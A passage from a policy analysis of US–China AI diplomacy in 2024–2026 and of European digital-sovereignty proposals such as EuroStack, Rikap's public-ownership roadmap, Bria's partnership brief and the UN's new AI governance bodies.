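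Their examples of progress are nearly all Western. They mention EU–US cooperation, the overlap between American risk management guidance and the work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and a classification scheme from the OECD, which China does not belong to. They do not discuss China's role in international standards bodies, although half of the authors are Chinese.

That is a significant gap, because China is active in these bodies. The joint AI committee of ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and Chinese companies have proposed standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Interoperability with China's domestic standards would be limited, however. China and Europe could share a test of whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but not TC260's tests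 of whether its answers respect "core socialist values".

### Agreed principles and a "gloomy" outlook

Becker and colleagues see a global consensus on AI ethics. They point to the recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, and to the ideas, which recur in national documents, that AI should serve human welfare and be fair, transparent and interpretable. They also find agreement that governments need to regulate AI and educate the public about it, but they call the prospect of a global consensus on regulation "gloomy".

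The two findings are compatible because a government can endorse fairness while deciding for itself what the word means, and the UNESCO recommendation is not binding. Regulation creates winners and losers because it determines who must disclose what, who may sell where and who checks compliance. According to the paper, there is no agreed definition of the general interest in AI, and regional coordination already shows signs of separate blocs. The paper describes "political wisdom addressing geopolitical distrust" as a necessary step and does not rule out success if governments want it. However, no American experts took part in the project, so its judgement about the most important relationship, between the US and China, rests on the views of Chinese and third-country experts.

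### Quan Zhao's case for cooperation

Three years later, *Der falsche Wettlauf* ("The wrong race") took a more hopeful view. The essay appeared in IPG Journal, the foundation's German-language journal, on 10 September 2026, two weeks before Xi Jinping visited Washington. FES did not commission it. The Jakarta Post had printed the English version a week earlier, crediting Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers worldwide. The author, Quan Zhao, is probably the trade adviser of that name at the International Trade Centre, a Geneva agency of the UN and the World Trade Organization. That Quan Zhao had previously negotiated for China at the World Trade Organization, according to a 2021 speaker biography from IISD, a sustainable development think tank.

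Zhao starts from the summit's expected agenda of making powerful models safe and keeping them away from terrorists and criminals. Competition overshadows that aim, beginning with the dispute over semiconductor restrictions. Zhao argues that almost any understanding will be impossible if the two presidents see AI only in terms of rivalry and mistrust, and that they should look instead at the danger the next stage of AI could pose to both countries. In the English version, *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI*, Zhao (2026) adds that governments have to prepare before they are certain when the possible outcomes are systemic and irreversible.

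The Shanghai paper uses the same reasoning for domestic regulation, where it calls on governments to act before disasters occur. This reasoning is harder to apply between rivals. Fear of the same accident gives both governments a reason to talk, but each still has an incentive to get ahead and may prefer that the other slow down. Each must also be able to check that the other keeps its promises, and neither will want to show its most advanced models to a competitor.

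Singer (2026) gives a more practical version of the case in a Foreign Policy essay, *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*. Singer argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus, because a model that helps terrorists endangers both, wherever it was built. Singer rejects the demand for full treaties, because the two governments can't yet agree on the most serious risks, and also rejects the belief that China will negotiate only if it is desperate. Unlike Zhao, who wants the leaders to change how they see the technology, Singer thinks they can make progress with the views they have.

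### The 2026 summits

Earlier attempts give some support to the sceptics. According to Singer and Sheehan, when officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss AI safety, while China's delegation consisted more of diplomats with other priorities, and the talks stalled. The two governments did reach one formal agreement that year. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, recalls that Biden and Xi jointly stated in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers one narrow use of AI and includes no means of verification.

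By May 2026, Singer thought a new dialogue could succeed where others had failed (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026). Shortly before the September summit, Campbell thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026).

Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September with a two-month extension of the trade truce (Yang, 2026, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*). On AI, the American side announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). These are procedures that don't limit what a company or an army may do with AI.

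Experts disagreed about how much this was worth. In a Carnegie commentary, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) accused both governments and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action". The five specialists in *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) were divided over the summit as a whole. The analysts in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) accepted that the two countries share the risk but saw competition as an obstacle to cooperation.

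Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and most of what is known about the result comes from remarks and each side's own account. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent's version, if accurate, is much broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither government can hold the other to it until both publish it. The economist Stephen Roach complained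 of a "lack of substance" at the meeting, according to a headline on interest.co.nz.

So far, events fit the Shanghai paper's forecast better than Zhao's hopes. The two governments can agree on the principle of human control but have no common rules for applying it. Zhao was right that fear of the technology could bring the presidents to discuss it, and right about the obstacles, since Washington tightened its chip controls in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims. It also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks, which left the United States to propose many of the topics. The incident channel may be more useful than the broader promises, because a government can warn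 a rival about an accident without trusting it or agreeing on anything else.

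## A European strategy between the two powers and through the United Nations

The European Union takes no part in the talks between Trump and Xi. Between 2024 and 2026, FEPS and FES jointly published three texts on what the EU could do on its own and with other countries. *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem* (Bria, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) collects chapters by nine authors who don't all agree. Rikap (2025) argues for a digital economy built around public institutions in *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty*. The third text is Bria's brief of February 2026.

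| | Study, December 2024 | Roadmap, September 2025 | Brief, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Secure access to critical resources and infrastructure; in one chapter, also people's ability to understand, shape and switch technologies | Democratic control by states and their people of technologies essential to their lives and self-government | The capacity for real choice, which cooperation can increase |
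| What Europe should do | Build EuroStack, enforce existing law, attach conditions to public money for AI | Build a public cloud marketplace, public AI models and a research agency | Build EuroStack and share digital infrastructure with partner countries |
| Who would own it | Companies, public bodies and user communities | Public institutions, with private services on top | A mix of public and private owners, with public control of key infrastructure |
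| Who would pay | A €10 billion fund, the EU budget, the European Investment Bank and private investors | Partly taxes on digital services and levies on data; no total given | EU funds, development banks and private capital |
| United States and China | Europe can't outspend them but can apply its laws to both countries' companies | Big technology companies from both pose the same danger | Resist American technology policy, but work with both powers where interests align |

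These three opinions are not independent, because Bria wrote both the brief and the study's chapter on industrial policy, and Rikap contributed to the main EuroStack report.

The definitions lead to different policies. *Open but Not Powerless*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), defines digital sovereignty as the EU's capacity for strategic independence. A European company with a monopoly on cloud services could meet that definition but would fail Rikap's, because the public would still have no say over the technology.

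### EuroStack, layer by layer

Bria coined the name EuroStack and leads the initiative. The main report is by Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025), in *EuroStack*, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned it. The report divides digital infrastructure into seven layers:

1. Raw materials, energy and skilled workers. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths.
2. Chips. Europe uses about 20 percent of the world's microchips and makes 9 percent. The report recommends energy-saving designs and RISC-V, an open standard for processors that requires no licence fee.
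3. Networks, from mobile masts to undersea cables. Europe would extend its 5G networks and add backup connections.
4. Connected devices, such as phones and industrial sensors, which would follow common European standards.
5. Cloud services. Mid-sized data centres and public supercomputers would form a linked network under European law.
6. Software. Microsoft, Apple and Google hold more than 90 percent of the European market for operating systems. The planned alternative, EuroOS, includes a digital identity wallet and the digital euro.
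7. Data and AI. Europe would create shared pools of data and offer AI models as a service. Since 2017, American developers have produced about 70 percent of the world's foundation models, the large models on which others build applications.

The report proposes a European product or service for every layer except the first. Bria's later brief partly fills this gap with safeguards for mining, such as water studies before projects begin and respect for indigenous peoples' rights.

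Chips are probably the hardest layer. The EU wants to make 20 percent of the world's chips by 2030, and much of that plan depended on a €30 billion Intel factory in Germany. Intel had already postponed the factory when the report appeared, and cancelled it in July 2025. RISC-V, an open design, could make Europe less dependent on foreign processor designs, but Europe would still lack a factory that can make advanced AI chips. Rikap sees little chance of catching up with Nvidia or TSMC in the short or medium term and recommends that Europeans buy AI chips jointly to get better terms.

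The whole programme would cost about €300 billion by 2035, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *EuroStack*, beginning with a €10 billion technology fund. Europe could afford this, since it is about €30 billion a year, or less than 0.2 percent of the EU's economic output. It is less clear what the money would buy. The think tank CEPS (2025), which supported the report, defends the sum by comparing it with the US CHIPS Act, which it says provided €280 billion for a single layer. But most of the $280 billion in that act was for general scientific research, and only about $52 billion was for chips. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026).

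€300 billion over ten years is therefore too little to match American companies in every layer. It could pay for a dependable alternative for hospitals, courts and ministries. That would reduce the harm from a cut-off even if most private customers stayed with Amazon or Microsoft.

### Public ownership or European champions

Bria's 2024 chapter takes Airbus as a model. Several governments pooled resources to create the company, which now competes with Boeing. Rikap's models are CERN (the European physics laboratory) and INRIA (France's public institute for computer science). The choice of model affects who decides what the technology is for. Airbus answers to shareholders and customers, while Rikap wants governing bodies that include trade unions and civil society.

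In the same study, Sophie Bloemen of the Commons Network makes a good argument against relying on national champions, which is that a strong domestic industry can't guarantee sovereignty because its owners can sell. Bria's own chapter reports that non-European investors buy about 75 percent of Europe's high-tech companies in late-stage development. Bloemen prefers cooperatives and "digital commons", which their users and developers govern together. Bria tries to solve the problem with conditions on public money, such as profit-sharing and reinvestment, but its owners can still sell a company after it has met them.

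Rikap also disagrees with EuroStack about how to organise the cloud. EuroStack would link many providers in a federation. Rikap thinks a purely decentralised system such as Gaia-X, an earlier Franco-German project, can't compete, because customers like having one place to rent computing power, buy software and sell their own services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer this and control around 65 percent of the global market. Rikap would therefore create a single public marketplace, perhaps starting with health or education. The explanation of why customers stay with the big providers is convincing, but the proposal requires governments to run a service almost as convenient as theirs.

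The two proposals also differ in how far public bodies would cut ties with American suppliers. The EuroStack report suggests a "Europe-first, comply-or-explain" rule, under which an authority could still buy an American product if it gave its reasons. Rikap wants all public purchases of digital products to go through the public system. A hospital whose best diagnostic software runs only on an American cloud could keep it under the first rule but might lose it under the second. Public bodies that cut ties would lose out early, as they moved data, retrained staff and gave up some functions, while the protection would matter mainly in a crisis. The EuroStack rule is safer until European replacements have been shown to work.

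Rikap also overstates the danger by writing that losing Microsoft services "completely paralysed" the International Criminal Court, when the known disruption was to its prosecutor's account.

European companies support the less strict version. In EuroStack's *Open Letter* (2025), they asked the Commission for more technological independence across all layers of infrastructure. Many of them would profit from rules that favour European suppliers. The Social Democrats in the European Parliament combined both ideas, calling for European ownership criteria and platforms under "democratic public governance", according to Agence Europe's *S&D group in European Parliament wants “European ownership criteria”*.

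Two chapters of the 2024 study question the idea of catching up through spending. Leevi Saari warns that public money for AI could end up with American suppliers. Fabian Ferrari, José van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch propose "conditional computing", in which anyone who sells to public AI projects or uses public computers must meet social and environmental conditions. They cite Mistral, which experimented on an EU supercomputer and later trained its model on Nvidia chips rented from the American provider CoreWeave. Their positive example is Finland's LUMI supercomputer, which runs on hydropower and open-source software. However, its chips come from AMD, so it reduces dependence on Nvidia but not on the United States.

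These authors also suspected that the AI boom was a bubble and that larger models would bring smaller returns. Since then, models have improved very quickly, and by late 2026 the best ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Attaching conditions to public money remains sensible, but staying out of the race now looks more damaging than it did in 2024.

### Regulation and American retaliation

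Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in the 2024 study that no investment will be big enough to help European start-ups unless the EU also enforces its rules against the American and Chinese companies that dominate the market. Many of these dominant companies have their European base in Ireland, so strict enforcement of data protection there would affect their business across the EU. It would also stop platforms from using sensitive personal data to recommend content unless users agreed. Smaller European companies would face no new rules.

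Rikap doubts that breaking up the largest companies would achieve much, since separate firms can keep sharing data. Rikap proposes giving states a "golden share" in the European subsidiaries of large digital companies, which would let governments inspect new services and algorithms.

Washington treats even existing EU rules as hostile. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules harm American technology companies. In December, the US trade representative named Mistral and the software company SAP among possible targets for retaliation. That month the United States also imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, and on leaders of two organisations that work against online hate and disinformation. Bria describes the message as a warning that anyone who regulates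 American platforms will face retaliation. (The brief calls Marco Rubio a senator, but Rubio was by then secretary of state.)

The threats haven't stopped enforcement. The EU fined the platform X €120 million in December 2025, after Trump's warning. But in November the Commission had proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. American pressure may have been one of several reasons, as European companies had also wanted a delay.

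The threat to withhold chips supports Bria's view that regulation alone is not enough, because a regulator has less freedom when the other side controls something it needs. However, EuroStack would take years to protect the EU from such threats, and a rule favouring European suppliers would probably provoke retaliation. The EU could reduce that risk by starting with defence, health and government data, where it can justify the rule on security grounds.

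### The trade deal and $40 billion in chips

Bria argues that the EU's 2025 trade deal with the United States gives up strategic autonomy in exchange for lower tariffs. The brief lists purchases of about $40 billion in Nvidia chips and up to $750 billion in American energy, along with hundreds of billions in European investment in the United States.

The EU–US joint statement of 21 August 2025 confirms the chip figure, but its terms are weaker than Bria suggests. The EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. The statement sets no deadline and doesn't mention Nvidia, although Nvidia would probably receive most of the money. The Commission also can't order private companies to buy chips, so this political promise has no clear means of enforcement.

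The purchase is not much of a sacrifice either, because Europe needs AI chips and can't yet make comparable ones. Rikap's proposal for joint purchasing would send money to the same suppliers but give the buyers more bargaining power.

Another part of the statement supports Bria's criticism better. The EU plans to align its technology security requirements with American ones to keep technology from reaching "destinations of concern". In return, the United States will try to make chip exports to Europe easier. This could give Washington influence over which customers European data centres accept, especially Chinese ones. But the EU would benefit from more reliable access to chips, since 17 of its 27 member states would have faced quotas under the Biden administration's framework.

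The brief says less about how Europe should deal with China. It describes the United States as Europe's most important security ally and China's model as incompatible with fundamental rights, but most of its specific complaints are about Washington. Bria wants Europe to cooperate with both countries on climate change, pandemics, financial stability, AI weapons and nuclear non-proliferation, which are plausible common interests. The brief also lists limits on monopolies and on exports of surveillance technology for authoritarian uses. Europe would have to bargain for these limits because they would require each government to act against its own companies.

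### Partnerships beyond Europe

Bria's foreign policy proposals begin with countries that are building digital systems of their own:

- With India, Europe would work on open-source software and the management of data, drawing on India Stack, a set of public digital services that reaches hundreds of millions of people.
- With Brazil, it would cooperate on digital payments, AI governance and forest monitoring. Brazil's central bank runs the instant payment system Pix.
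- With the African Union, it would expand internet connections and cloud capacity and link data centres that use clean energy.
- With ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, it would agree on common standards and develop alternatives to the largest cloud providers.

Pix also shows the limits of this approach. Rikap points out that Google later integrated Pix into Google Wallet, so a successful public service can still bring customers to an American platform.

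The brief's near-term targets are agreements with at least three partners, such as India, Brazil and one African regional body, and a "digital commons" coalition with founding commitments from at least ten non-EU states. Europe would also set up a Multilateral Compute Access Facility to offer developing countries subsidised time on powerful computers. A climate-modelling pilot would serve at least five countries. It could be run from Bologna, which already has an AI centre and European weather computers.

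Bologna would be a practical site, because a data centre in Brazil or Indonesia could fall under Washington's new licence rule for chips. Keeping the machines in Italy would avoid that problem but leave the partner countries dependent on Europe. They would gain more independence if they helped govern the facility and had a guaranteed share of its computing time.

The brief sets no budget for the facility but points to existing EU funds. Global Gateway, the EU's programme for infrastructure abroad, aims for €300 billion in public and private investment from 2021 to 2027, about half of it for Africa. (This is separate from EuroStack's €300 billion.) The EU's main fund for development and foreign cooperation has €79.5 billion for the same period. Bria also mentions an October 2025 package of nearly €12 billion for South Africa, which includes digital connections.

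Less money is available than these figures suggest. The programmes also pay for energy, transport, health and education, and the development fund supports Global Gateway, so the two sums overlap. Both end in 2027. Bria's request for dedicated money in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 is therefore more important than these totals.

### A coalition or a third bloc

Bria wants a coalition of states that refuse to choose between American and Chinese systems, but rejects a European "techno-bloc". The coalition could still become a bloc if members had to give up other suppliers or if its standards excluded outsiders. The brief requires neither, and open standards would let members use products from anywhere.

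European procurement is a bigger problem. The Bertelsmann Stiftung mentions a possible "Buy European Act", which would put Indian and Brazilian companies at a disadvantage as well as American ones. Partners would then have reason to doubt Bria's promise of reciprocity. The EU could open its preferred-supplier rules to coalition members, but that would weaken the support for European industry that EuroStack's business backers want.

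Raw materials create a similar conflict. Bria cites FES research in which civil society groups in Latin America and Africa object to their regions only supplying minerals to Europe. She therefore calls for processing plants and technology transfer in the producing countries. This would raise the cost of the lowest layer of EuroStack but give those countries a better reason to cooperate.

The coalition is also hard to call democratic, since ASEAN and the African Union include authoritarian governments. Its likely members already have other ties. Australia and Singapore, which Bria names as natural partners, belong to Pax Silica, and polling from January 2026 that Bria cites found that majorities in India, Brazil and South Africa see China as an ally or a necessary partner. These countries will probably work with Europe on particular projects while keeping their ties to both powers. Such a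 loose coalition would not be a third bloc, but it would also have little power to resist the United States and China.

### The United Nations

Bria wants to connect these partnerships to the United Nations through the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024 as part of the wider Pact for the Future. The compact covers internet access, human rights online, data and AI. It is not a treaty and can't force governments to act. Bria writes that it treats core digital systems and AI as global public goods, but the text counts open AI models, open-source software and open data as digital public goods, not AI as a whole.

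In August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year, and companies, researchers and civil society also take part. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence in an annual report, which must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, where the panel is to present its reports.

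Member states have established a forum and a scientific advisory panel, but neither body can make binding rules. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American official had told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. China supports a larger UN role and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which it hopes to host in Shanghai. Without American support, the UN bodies have little influence over the companies with the strongest models.

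Bria wants Europe to bring the dialogue a proposal on transparent algorithms, fundamental rights and "compute accountability", meaning public reporting on who has access to large amounts of computing power. A binding version has little chance, in line with the Shanghai paper's pessimism about global regulation, but voluntary reporting is more realistic. Europe could begin by publishing figures for its own public computers and asking coalition members to do the same. The scientific panel could use these figures to measure the gap between rich and poor countries without waiting for Washington or Beijing to agree.
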